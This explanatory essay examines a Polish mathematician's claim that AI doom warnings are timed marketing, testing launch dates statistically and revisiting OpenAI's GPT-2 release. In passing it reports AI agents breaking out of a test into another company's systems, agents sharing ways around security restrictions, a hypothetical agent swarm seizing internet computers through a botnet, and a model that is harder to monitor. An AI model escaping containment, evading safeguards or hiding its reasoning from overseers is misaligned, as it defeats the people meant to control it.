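# Marcin Marciniak's claim that AI doom warnings are largely marketing

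## What Marciniak said, and the events he was responding to

Marcin Marciniak is a mathematician and a dean at the University of Gdańsk in Poland. In September 2026 he told the Polish news site naTemat.pl that warnings about the destructive power of artificial intelligence (AI) usually come just when a company is announcing a new model, and that a sceptic should wonder whether this is clever marketing. The remark takes up only a few sentences in a wide-ranging and good-humoured interview. It is worth examining because many other people made the same accusation that autumn, that the companies building AI talk about catastrophe because the talk is good for business.

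The dispute is about doom warnings, which are public statements that AI could cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or the loss of control over AI systems. These warnings are puzzling because many of the best-known ones come from executives and researchers at the firms that make the technology, above all OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic, which makes a family of models called Claude. Both firms compete to sell frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time. A frontier model may fall behind within months, so the firms release new ones often, and each release is an occasion for large claims about what the new model can do.

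Most of the warnings of September 2026 concerned AI agents, which are AI systems that plan their own steps and use tools to pursue a goal someone has set. Marciniak told his interviewer that an ordinary language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, waits for a question and answers it, while an agent works in several stages, assessing its intermediate results, picking its sources and tools, and deciding what to do next. He said a literature search that runs every Friday may be plain automation, but it becomes a task for an agent once the system finds the publications itself, judges how much they matter and writes the summary. "Nothing scary," he added. People call a large group of agents working together a swarm, and news reports used that word widely in the days before he spoke.

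### The interview

Maciej Bąk of naTemat.pl conducted the interview. It appeared between 12 and 21 September 2026, and in it Bąk brings up an essay dated 12 September.

The University of Gdańsk's short profile, *Marcin Marciniak*, gives Marciniak's field as mathematical physics. He took his doctorate in 1998 with a dissertation on quantum groups, and has since worked on functional analysis and operator algebras (roughly, the mathematics of the infinite-dimensional spaces in which quantum theory takes place) and on quantum information, including entanglement. He has been dean of the Faculty of Mathematics, Physics and Informatics since 2024. He uses AI as a tool in his work. He leads a project that models sea waves around offshore wind farms with stochastic differential equations and AI, and he told Bąk that he uses language models to look for papers. None of this is research on AI safety,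 and he did not present it as such. He can judge as well as anyone whether warnings cluster around launches, since that is a question about dates, but his research gives him no special authority on the technical question of whether agents could escape human control.

Bąk opened by asking whether the world was now heading for the science fiction of *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or an episode of *Black Mirror*. Marciniak said it was heading for none of them. He said that people have equipped themselves with some new tools, and that there are many alarming reports about those tools "meant to shake us". His examples were AI soon taking control of the world, quantum computers breaking every cipher, and surveillance from all sides. Only the first of these is a doom warning in the sense used here.

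Bąk then said he might not take the warnings seriously if some of them did not come from the people who build the most advanced systems. His objection relied on the builders' inside knowledge. Marciniak accepted that builders issue some of the warnings but disputed that this was a reason to take them seriously. He said that anyone who looked more carefully at when the warnings appear might notice "a certain correlation". They usually appear, he said, when one of the companies is announcing the launch of a new product, such as a language model.

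Bąk gave an example. OpenAI had just released its new model, GPT-6 Astra, and he had seen a showy advertisement for it in which people stood before a huge screen and gave spoken orders while the machine did everything for them. It reminded him of *Black Mirror*. Marciniak agreed, and said that because speeches full of warnings correlate with the arrival of new models, a sceptical person "such as me" should consider whether this is chance or perhaps "a cleverly conceived marketing campaign".

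He immediately qualified this, saying that he appreciated the models' abilities and understood the dangers they might create, but cautioned against taking "such black visions" too literally. He said nobody had yet confirmed that such models can take control of the world. He described at some length an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems, but he did not think it was time to start being afraid. He said he was "fairly sceptical" of apocalyptic theories.

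Marciniak's claim is weaker than the headline suggests. In English, it reads: "Will AI take control of the world? Prof. Marciniak: Let's not exaggerate. There's a lot of marketing in it." In the exchange about timing, he raises marketing as one of two possibilities that a sceptic should weigh, but the headline presents it as a finding. Summarising his view as "AI doom warnings are largely marketing" overstates it further, because "largely" implies more than half and "a lot" does not. He is not neutral, though. He counts himself among the sceptics, offers no innocent explanation of the correlation other than chance, and later in the conversation readily agrees with an even less flattering account of the companies' motives. He seems to suspect marketing and to think the suspicion reasonable, but he does not claim to have shown it.

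His wording also leaves open whose launch counts. He says "one of the companies" announces a product and somebody warns, but he does not require the warning to come from the same company, or from someone who works at any of them. The Polish verb he uses, *zapowiadać*, means to announce something in advance, so on a strict reading the warning should come before the model's release or with the first news of it. On a loose reading, any warning within a week or two of any major release would fit. The events of that September look rather different depending on which reading is used.

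### September 2026

OpenAI said in August that it would slow the development of Astra because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). The public therefore heard that the model was dangerous about a month before people could use it.

OpenAI released Astra on Thursday 3 September. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls the model a "generational leap" and suggests that people may come to see it as the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a loosely defined term for AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Ruberry reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) that OpenAI also said Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, and that the company limited the first release to businesses.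 OpenAI promoted the model on the social network X with the line "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you," in a post that NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT-6 Astra* reproduces.

The launch material also mentioned danger. OpenAI said that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own scheme for grading hazardous abilities. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI explained that Astra can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws, which can help defenders repair them but also calls for stronger safeguards. The same ability is therefore both a selling point and a reason for caution. But saying that a model is very good at hacking is different from saying that AI may escape control or kill people, and a tally that treats both as the same kind of warning will find far more "warnings" at launches than one that separates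 them.

Further alarms followed within days. On 4 September Reuters revealed that autonomous agents had overrun a German-language website for programmers in May and used it to share ways of getting round security restrictions. On 7 September a warning came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Rzeczpospolita's *Polak z OpenAI bije na alarm* (2026) ("A Pole from OpenAI sounds the alarm") reported that he had warned "right after the launch" of Astra that laboratories were losing control over the "thought processes" of AI, and that AI could manipulate people on a mass scale. It also reported that he had called for slower research. This fits Marciniak's description better than any other event that month, because the warning came from a very senior figure at the company that had launched Astra days earlier.

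By then, Polish journalists were already asking the question Marciniak would ask. On 8 September, Staszewska-Jedynasty (2026) noted in *AI spiskuje przeciwko ludziom?* ("Is AI conspiring against people?") that people had called Astra dangerously powerful, as they had earlier called Anthropic's model Mythos 5, and asked whom this narrative serves. Marciniak may well have met the idea in the press, though he credits nobody for it.

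Also on that Tuesday, 8 September, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a proof found by an internal AI system. It settles the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, and Bąk asked Marciniak what it meant for mathematicians. The same day, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic over what he considered irresponsible development, as MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported. He evidently expected to be accused of marketing, since Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him as writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." On Friday 11 September, Joe Benton, who had left a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that humanity "may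 not survive this transition", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down*.

The essay Bąk refers to, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, came out the next day. In it, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that the industry must slow the rate at which it makes models more capable (Amodei, 2026). He said he had come round to this view because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and because of the July incident, in which, as he saw it, a swarm of OpenAI's agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective".

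Most retellings of Amodei's warning left out its conditions. He asks the reader to imagine a swarm that is as misaligned as the one in July, meaning as ready to pursue aims its makers never intended, but more capable. Given how fast abilities are growing, he worries that within 6 to 12 months, or by some point between March and September 2027, such a swarm might be "capable of taking over the entire internet" through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that is under a single controller and hard to get rid of. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to grow if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails. He is worried about what a hypothetical swarm could do, but he does not forecast that a takeover will happen. His warning also concerns computers on the internet, whereas Marciniak's doubts were about models taking "control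 of the world". One could accept Marciniak's point that nobody has confirmed the larger danger and still find the smaller one credible.

*Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) explains what the essay commits Anthropic to, including the awkward detail that the first step of its three-part plan does not require the company to pause training its own models. But a reader who saw only the headline would have imagined something close to the films Bąk asked about.

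Amodei's essay mentions that Anthropic's earlier statements about risk had brought accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Sam Altman, the chief executive of rival company OpenAI, wrote within hours that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and promised to match Anthropic's first step by letting independent evaluators into OpenAI. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, wrote, "Dario is right." Berkowitz adds that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's for data centre capacity, so Musk was not purely a rival. The same report quotes the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who saw the essay as a bid to concentrate power in Anthropic's hands.

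Marciniak spoke after a much-advertised launch had been followed by nine days of alarm, and the heads of rival companies had then agreed in public that their industry was moving too fast. A sceptic could understandably find this a little convenient, but the people who raised the alarm were a varied group. Pachocki worked for the company that had just launched a model, Amodei ran its main competitor, and Coxon and Benton were leaving that competitor or had already left. If their warnings served to advertise Astra, three of these four people were advertising somebody else's product. A defender of the marketing reading can answer that talk of dangerous power raises the value of the whole industry, including Anthropic's share of it. That may be right, but it is a different claim from saying that the warnings were a campaign timed to a launch.

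Other experts in the Polish press voiced the same suspicion as Marciniak. Interia Biznes' *Zagłada ludzkości czy marketingowy chwyt?* ("The annihilation of humanity or a marketing trick?") reports that some experts believe the makers of AI issue such warnings as a marketing device.

### The argument in numbered steps

Marciniak was chatting with a journalist and did not lay out his reasoning as a proof. His reasoning is set out in order below, with the unstated steps filled in.

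1. Doom warnings usually appear when a company is announcing a new model.
2. Marketing explains this pattern better than chance does, and better than the news does.
3. The companies gain from the warnings.
4. Therefore the public should not take the warnings literally.

The first premise is the timing claim. Marciniak states it outright, using the word "usually", but he cites no dates or tally when he does, and his interviewer supplies the only example in the exchange. It is the only premise that counting could settle, and a count would first require definitions of "warning" and "announcement" and a limit on how many days apart the two can be.

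As for the second, Marciniak offers a choice between chance and a campaign, which leaves out the most ordinary explanation, that warnings and launches have a common cause. When a company builds a model that can do something new and hazardous, it has a product to sell and other people have a reason to worry, so the launch and the warnings come in the same week without anyone planning it. This is why premise 2 mentions news. Marciniak himself provides support for this explanation. Right after the sentence about the correlation, he remarks that each successive model is, of course, better than the last and carries out more complicated tasks. If so, an honest observer would also have more to warn about at each launch than in the months between. The correlation may therefore be real and still be weak evidence about motive.

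The third premise, implied by the word "marketing", is that fear attracts customers. The suspicion makes no sense without it, because companies don't run campaigns to drive customers away. From here on, "the marketing claim" means that doom warnings are intended to raise the value of the companies' products and shares, or have that effect. These two possibilities call for different evidence. Marciniak's phrase "cleverly conceived" implies that executives intend the effect, but they could also be sincere and impress investors and customers without intending to.

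The three premises do not by themselves show that the warnings should not be taken literally, because a person can profit from saying something true. The argument also needs the assumption, which Marciniak never states, that a warning is poor evidence when the person giving it profits from it. With that assumption, the timing claim can answer Bąk's objection. Bąk had treated the builders' worry as evidence because the builders know more. If they would have sounded worried anyway, for commercial reasons, their worry is not evidence either way, and discounting it gives no reason to think the models are safe. Marciniak's own caveat, that he understands the dangers the models may create, suggests that he sees this. His conclusion is best read as advice to discount the warnings, which one can accept while leaving open how dangerous the models are.

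Marciniak also leaned towards a claim outside the numbered argument, that doom warnings and calls for a slowdown serve to hold back rivals (the competition claim). Bąk had pointed out that Amodei's warning came with calls for limits on AI development, and that some people saw this as an attempt to eliminate competitors. He asked whether it was all a smokescreen for a game that large corporations were playing over everyone's heads. Marciniak replied that he could "definitely" lean towards that interpretation. He accepted it more firmly than he had asserted the marketing claim, but he gave less support for it. He went on to say that steam engines and railways spread without anyone's plan, which bears on whether regulation can work at all, not on what Amodei wanted from it.

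The timing claim and the competition claim are less compatible than they seem in the interview. A company with a new model to sell wants customers to have it at once, but strict rules may delay its next model along with everybody else's. It could still want both quick sales and strict rules if it expected the rules to hurt its rivals more. But the timing claim hardly supports the competition claim, since a firm that hopes to burden its rivals with regulation has no particular need to wait for a launch. It would do better to speak when legislators are paying attention, which in September 2026 was after a security incident and a much-publicised resignation.

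## Whether warnings coincide with model launches

Marciniak told Bąk that doom warnings usually appear when a company announces a new model. The claim is hard to disprove in this form. Companies release models so often that almost any warning has some launch near it, so a critic who can choose the launch after seeing the warning will nearly always find one. A fair test has to define in advance what counts as a warning, what counts as a launch, whose launches count, and how many days may separate the two.

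A narrow definition of "warning" covers only warnings of doom. A broader one adds statements that a particular model is good at something dangerous, such as hacking, and predictions of serious harm short of catastrophe, such as mass unemployment. A launch here means the day a company first lets outsiders use a new flagship, which is a general-purpose model from its top tier. This leaves out cheaper models, image and voice models, and new features in old products.

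A test could count only launches by the speaker's own company, or launches by any of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Marciniak's wording permits the broader count, but the narrower one better fits the suspicion of a planned campaign, since few firms plan campaigns around a rival's release date. It is reasonable to count warnings made within seven days before or after a launch. Repeating the test with fourteen days would show how much the result depends on that limit.

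As of December 2026, no systematic study appears to have compared the dates of AI warnings with the dates of model launches. The closest work, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), compares the risks that companies disclose in their official filings with recorded AI incidents. Of the 972 times a company began to disclose a type of risk, only 6% came within twelve months after an incident of its own. Incidents of the same type at other companies preceded 98% of them, but such incidents are so common that this is almost no evidence of cause. Model launches are also so common that a warning close to one would be little evidence that the two are connected.

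That study also found that companies began making these disclosures at around the same time, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Microsoft had disclosed five types of risk in 2018, but before 2023 no more than 5% of the companies studied had disclosed any one of them. So one famous launch did change how much companies said about risk, but they said it in legal filings, which few people would consider advertising.

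Two other works are related to the subject, but neither measures how close in time warnings are to model launches. *Unmitigated?* (2026) estimates that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest companies publicly acknowledge no AI risks, and finds that companies seldom mention the most severe risks other than weapons and cyberattacks. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) describes fears about the end of civilisation surfacing "at certain intervals" after ChatGPT appeared, and illustrates this with quotations and news events.

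### Twelve warnings

The table below lists twelve well-known warnings, on the broad reading. Each came from a company that builds AI, from its chief executive or chief scientist, or from an open letter that leaders of such companies signed. Each company has at most one entry of its own per month, so that a burst of statements counts once. The list is a sample, and other warnings would qualify. It probably favours the timing claim, because a warning issued in the week of a launch gets extra attention and critics remember it for its timing.

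Most of the 2026 launch dates come from Evertune, a company that tracks AI products for marketers. Its list omits GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, and seems to date two of Meta's 2025 models to April 2026. That apparent error is one reason to leave Meta out of the count.

| Date of warning | Speaker and subject | Nearest flagship launch by the speaker's company | Nearest flagship launch by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google |
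|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Feb 2019 | OpenAI, on misuse of GPT-2 | GPT-2, same day | Same |
| 22 Mar 2023 | Open letter calling for a six-month pause | None (a non-profit organised it) | GPT-4, 8 days earlier |
| 30 May 2023 | Joint statement on the risk of extinction | PaLM 2, from signatories' company Google, 20 days earlier | Same |
| 28 May 2025 | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), on job losses | Claude Opus 4, 6 days earlier | Same |
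| 7 Apr 2026 | Anthropic, on the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos Preview, same day | Same |
| Early June 2026 | Anthropic, on AI that builds AI | Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May) or Claude Fable 5 (9 June), within 6 days | Same |
| 8 June 2026 | Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI), on catastrophic risk | GPT-5.6 preview, 18 days later | Claude Fable 5, 1 day later |
| Late July 2026 | Altman, on a possible need to slow down | GPT-5.6 preview, more than 3 weeks earlier | Claude Opus 5 (24 July), within 7 days |
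| 7 Sept 2026 | Pachocki, on losing control of AI's "thought processes" | GPT-6 Astra, 4 days earlier | Same |
| 12 Sept 2026 | Amodei, on swarms of agents | Claude Opus 5.5, 10 days later | GPT-6 Astra, 9 days earlier |
| 30 Nov 2026 | Amodei, in a second essay on slowing down | Claude Mythos 5.2, 21 days earlier | Gemini 4 Neon, 12 days earlier |
| 5 Dec 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, on weaknesses in cryptography | Both companies' November models, more than 2 weeks earlier | Gemini 4 Neon, 17 days earlier |

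Two of the dates are approximate. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* places Anthropic's June paper, *When AI builds itself*, in the week before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 on 28 May, so every day of that week is within six days of one of the two launches. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) dates Altman's July remark only to "late July", but every day from 21 to 31 July is within a week of Anthropic's launch on the 24th. Either of the last two rows could still change from a miss to a hit if a flagship model launches in the week after the statement.

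Five of the twelve warnings came within seven days of a launch by the speaker's own company, and seven came within seven days of a launch by any of the three companies. With a fourteen-day limit, these totals rise to six and ten. "Usually" is therefore wrong if only launches by the speaker's own company count. If launches by any of the three count, it is barely right with the seven-day limit and clearly right with the fourteen-day limit, which makes the window about a month wide.

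The narrow reading, which counts only doom warnings, changes the result more than the choice of window does. It excludes four entries, the statements about GPT-2, jobs, Mythos Preview and cryptography. Of the remaining eight, only Anthropic's June paper and Pachocki's warning came within a week of a launch by the speaker's own company. The two statements made on the day of a launch, about GPT-2 and Mythos Preview, both describe what a new model could do in the wrong hands. They are the best examples for Marciniak's claim about dates, but his scepticism was about AI taking control of the world, and neither company was warning of that.

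Read strictly, his verb *zapowiadać* excludes warnings that follow a release. Only four of the twelve warnings clearly came on the day of a launch or shortly before one, even counting launches by rivals, and Altman's July remark might be a fifth. The other warnings that fell close to a launch came after it.

Critics sometimes stretch the idea of a launch much further. The Hindu paired the 2023 pause letter with the fact that Elon Musk, who signed it, founded his own AI company the same month and released its first model, Grok, that November. The founding may well bear on Musk's sincerity, but Grok appeared more than seven months after the letter. If that counts as coinciding with a launch, almost any warning by anyone in the industry could be treated as a product announcement.

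### How often chance alone would produce a match

Seven matches in twelve means little until one knows the base rate, which is how often a coincidence would occur by chance alone. Suppose that launches come at random at an average rate of *r* per day. A warning falls within seven days of a launch if there is at least one launch in a stretch of fifteen days: the seven before, the day itself and the seven after. The chance of no launch in that stretch is e^(−15*r*), so the chance of at least one is

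1 − e^(−15*r*).

Two hypothetical rates show how much the chance of a coincidental match depends on *r*. A date picked at random has a 63% chance of falling within a week of a launch if there are 24 launches a year, and a 22% chance if there are six. Suppose a critic finds at least eight matches among ten warnings. With 24 launches a year, chance alone would produce that many matches about 21% of the time, so the finding would be unimpressive. With six a year, it would do so about 0.015% of the time, and chance would be a very poor explanation.

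The actual rates in 2026 were close to these. The counts below are from Evertune's list, with Astra added, and cover the 183 days from 1 April to 30 September. Because the launch dates are known, one can also count the days within a week of a launch instead of using the formula.

| Launches counted | Number | Chance of a match by the formula | Actual share of days within a week of a launch | Chance of 8 or more matches in 10, at the actual share |
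|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI flagships | 3 | 22% | 25% | 0.0004 |
| Anthropic flagships | 7 | 44% | 52% | 0.07 |
| Flagships from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google | 11 | 59% | 66% | 0.27 |
| New models of any kind from the three (separate dates) | 23 | 85% | 92% | 0.96 |

The actual shares are higher than the formula predicts because the launches were spread more evenly than random dates would be, so the fortnights around them overlapped less. Counting more companies soon makes the test worthless, because almost any warning would then coincide with a launch. LLM Gateway's *AI models released in 2026* lists 111 models from 18 providers by mid-August, or about one every two days.

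Six of the twelve warnings in the first table fall within those six months, and five of them came within a week of a flagship launch by one of the three companies. If each warning had a 66% chance of doing so, five or more would match about a third of the time. Three of the six came within a week of a launch by the speaker's own company. About 2.3 would be expected by chance, and three or more would occur about 42% of the time. These dates therefore show no sign that companies warn around launches more often than they would by chance.

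Six cases are also too few to rule out such a tendency. If launches by any of the three companies count, all six warnings would fall near a launch by chance about 8% of the time, so the looser version of the timing claim was close to untestable in 2026. The calculation also favors the critic in one respect, because it treats the warnings as independent. Two of them came within about a week of each other in June and two more within five days in September, and people respond to one another. Evidence for the claim would be stronger if it came from a company that rarely launches models. OpenAI had three flagship launches in the period, so if eight of its next ten warnings fell within a week of its own launches, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

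Amodei's essay of 12 September, which Bąk put to Marciniak, does not fit the pattern even under the most generous of these counts. It fell within the only four days that month, 11 to 14 September, that were more than a week from any new model by the three companies. A fourteen-day limit would include the essay, but it would also include about nine days in ten. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and would release Claude Opus 5.5 on the 22nd, so a sceptic could link the essay to Anthropic's own models rather than to OpenAI's Astra. But Anthropic released a flagship every 26 days on average, so Amodei would have struggled to find a date far from one.

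June 2026 offers a better case for the sceptic. Anthropic called for a coordinated "slowdown or pause" in the first week of the month. On Monday 8 June, OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki proposed an international body with the power to slow frontier development. Anthropic released Fable 5, its most capable public model, on Tuesday, and Amodei published a post on Wednesday saying that "the risks are clearly here". The Next Web noted that both companies also filed papers to sell shares in the same fortnight. This timing makes the suspicion of marketing understandable, and the count does not refute it for June. The count shows only that a week like this is not enough to support "usually".

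### GPT-2

People accused OpenAI of using fear as publicity seven years before Marciniak's interview. The warning and the launch were the same event, and we can now compare the warning with what happened.

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue a prompt for several fairly coherent paragraphs. Researchers normally published such models in full, but OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would withhold the full model, the data and the training code, and release only a much smaller version. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce abuse and spam in bulk. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it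 was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped to found Anthropic, were among the authors.

The reaction from specialists was mostly hostile. Writing the next day in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) reported that academics who work on language were complaining that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype. Packt Hub collected Twitter posts in which the researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of hyping its work and spreading fear, while Mark Riedl called the affair a "win-win-win" for the company. Riedl's point was that refusing to release a model makes it look more powerful and prevents others from checking whether it is.

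Others defended OpenAI's decision to withhold its full model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that nobody had ever been able to fake text so easily, and that researchers would have to start considering misuse before releasing their work.

The best evidence about motive comes from Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based on 42 interviews with AI researchers. A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said colleagues had told him not to release the model before the American elections of November 2018. He recalled sitting in an airport that winter, generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and being startled by how good the model had become. This sounds like real worry, and it began months before the announcement.

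Cameron also called withholding the model "a symbolic thing", meant to get researchers used to caution before it became urgent. Another reason was a January 2019 post by Google researchers about a related system, which mentioned "generating realistic, long articles" as an exciting application. Cameron and his colleagues concluded that others were about to start talking about the subject, and that "We should try and frame this." So they were managing public perception, and they chose their timing partly with a competitor in mind, but on this account they wanted to influence how researchers publish. Cameron also expected the reception to be awful, which seems to count against a publicity motive, although outrage can bring publicity too. This is his own side of the story, told after the event.

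OpenAI then released the model in steps, with a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model on 5 November, a date that Synced (2019) confirms. In its February announcement, OpenAI had promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review describes the "staged release" as a revision OpenAI made in May, so the company did not have the whole plan when it issued the warning.

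Between stages, OpenAI and outside partners looked for the harms it had predicted. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had built their own copies of GPT-2, which limited what withholding the model could achieve. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the previous version 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. An extremism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that the model could be tuned to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. But when OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

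Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe the search more fully in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. They monitored online forums and found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, though none seemed able to do much about it. The researchers believed that media attention after the first announcement had caused this discussion, which had declined by mid-May. They add that monitoring public forums could easily miss skilled groups, such as those working for governments.

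Clark looked back on the decision in an essay that Willison (2024) quotes in *GPT-2 five years later*. He thought that forecasters like him tend to be right about which harms will come, but have "a poor record" on their timing, scale and severity. Willison notes that by then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for around $20. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the staged release sparked debate, but that some researchers still recommended the method.

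OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 coincided with the model's launch, and the company certainly gained attention from it. But OpenAI had no product to sell in February 2019. It gave away the small model and set up a profit-making arm only the following month. The warning was premature, though OpenAI seems to have meant it. OpenAI also wanted to shape the debate. A count of warnings that coincide with launches would leave out all of this context.

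### Other reasons for warnings to cluster around launches

Even if a larger count found more matches than chance would produce, there would be other possible explanations besides marketing. The most obvious is that a new ability causes both the launch and the alarm. OpenAI's staff grew worried about GPT-2 because it wrote better than its predecessors, which is also why they had something to announce. Anthropic's June paper is similar. Part of its argument was that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's own software. This is a reason to worry about AI that improves itself, but it could also help sell Claude.

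Companies also publish their safety findings on release day. They usually release a flagship model with a system card, a long document on how the model behaved in tests, including tests of dangerous capabilities. The September launch of Astra shows how much alarming material this practice can produce. OpenAI presented Astra as its most aligned model, meaning the one that most reliably behaves as its makers intend, and also as its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The two descriptions are compatible, because a well-behaved model may still be able to break into computers when someone tells it to. OpenAI said it had taken extra time to meet its own safety and alignment standards before the release, according to NDTV Profit.

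A critic can fairly point out, though, that the two descriptions together make an excellent sales pitch, since they present the model as powerful enough to be dangerous and safe enough to buy. But OpenAI also disclosed things that an advertiser would leave out. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reports that, according to the system card, Astra is harder to monitor than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One cause is a technique called opaque recurrence, which can make it harder for researchers to follow the model's reasoning before it answers. Pachocki acknowledged at the time that monitoring was getting more difficult as models improved, partly because a stronger model can do hard tasks while writing out fewer of its steps, or none.

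This changes how we should read his warning of 7 September, the closest match that month to Marciniak's description. He warned about the loss of control over AI's "thought processes", a weakness that OpenAI had documented in the model it was selling. He therefore had a reason to speak that week that he would not have had in July. Saying that a new product is harder to supervise than the old one might impress some investors as a sign of power, but it would worry a corporate customer who has to answer for what the product does.

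Journalists add to the clustering of warnings around launches. A launch gives reporters a chance to question executives, and they tend to ask about large and frightening things. Horne reports that someone on the media call for Astra asked whether it was artificial general intelligence. Greg Brockman declined to say so for the company but said he personally thought "we're there". His answer was not a warning, but a remark about extinction could reach the papers the same way. Many statements that a company seems to volunteer at launch may be answers to questions, and a transcript would be needed to tell which.

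Other warnings follow events unrelated to a release. Altman made his remark in late July, the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In September, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic prompted a round of statements that nobody could have scheduled. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replies that Coxon is correct and personally puts the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, another research lead there, adds that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes a similar warning from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless they first find more robust ways to align it.

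Fortune (2026) attributed the wider spread of Coxon's post, compared with earlier warnings, to anxiety after the Hugging Face break-in and growing concern about jobs and data centres' energy use. It did not list a product launch among the reasons. A second Fortune article (2026) compared Coxon with Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in May 2023 to speak about the dangers. According to that article, AI was then "mostly a story of astonishment", and politicians were much less attentive.

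Counting warnings by date alone does not separate resignations in protest, like these two, from advertisements, so a high count would not be evidence of advertising. Coxon spoke exactly seven days after his own company, Anthropic, released Fable 5.1, so his warning would count as a match. Hinton spoke nine days before Google announced PaLM 2, so his would also count under a fourteen-day limit. Hardly anyone believes that either man was promoting the company he had just left.

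A better test is how often a launch comes with a warning. If companies routinely used doom to sell models, they should use it at most launches. For at least seven of the eleven flagship launches between April and September 2026, the table lists no warning from the launching company within a week before or after. Those launches include GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, major products that their makers had good reason to promote. A longer list of warnings might fill some of these gaps. But the launches with prominent warnings, above all Mythos Preview and Astra, were the ones where the company said the model had crossed a new threshold in hacking. That is roughly what one would expect if companies' alarm depends on what a model can do, though it also fits a company that plays up danger whenever it has some to show.

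## Whether announcing danger helps a company sell

Even if a company issued a warning with every launch, that would not show that warnings help it sell, since it might lose business each time. The accusation of marketing is also vague, because people who make it may mean any of three things.

People who call AI doom warnings marketing may mean that executives have planned a campaign around a danger they don't believe in (the deceit version). They may mean that executives do believe in the danger but mention it only when doing so helps their business (the opportunism version). Or they may mean only that a warning works as advertising, whatever the speaker intends (the side-effect version).

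Evidence of what people privately think would best show whether the warnings are deceitful. A memo ordering a scare before a launch would be strong evidence of deceit, as would an executive privately telling investors that the risk was nonsense. If people voiced the same worry where it could bring no publicity, that would count against deceit. The OpenAI employee who recalled being startled by GPT-2 months before the company announced it provides a little evidence of this kind, though he gave that account later.

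An opportunistic company would warn of danger when it was raising money and stop when a warning threatened a contract, and this pattern would leave public evidence. A critic might start with June 1, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for a share offering. Within days, it published *When AI builds itself*. But the critic would also have to find times when the company stayed quiet to protect a contract, which are harder to document.

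The side-effect version makes no claim about what anyone believes or intends, so the only way to test it is to look at how audiences behave. It is easy to assert but hard to check, and even if it is true, it doesn't show that anyone did anything wrong. The deceit version could be true even if the side-effect version is false, because marketers can be wrong about what sells.

### A resignation, an incident and an essay

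Jacob Coxon's resignation post is hard to explain as deceit. He had just left Anthropic in protest, so he would have had to be in on the plan and keep pretending for months. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* (2026) reports that he addressed a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. Opportunism explains the post no better, because he no longer had a product to promote. But the side-effect version is still plausible, because the post told readers not to "underestimate the power of this technology", and an investor could take that as a testimonial.

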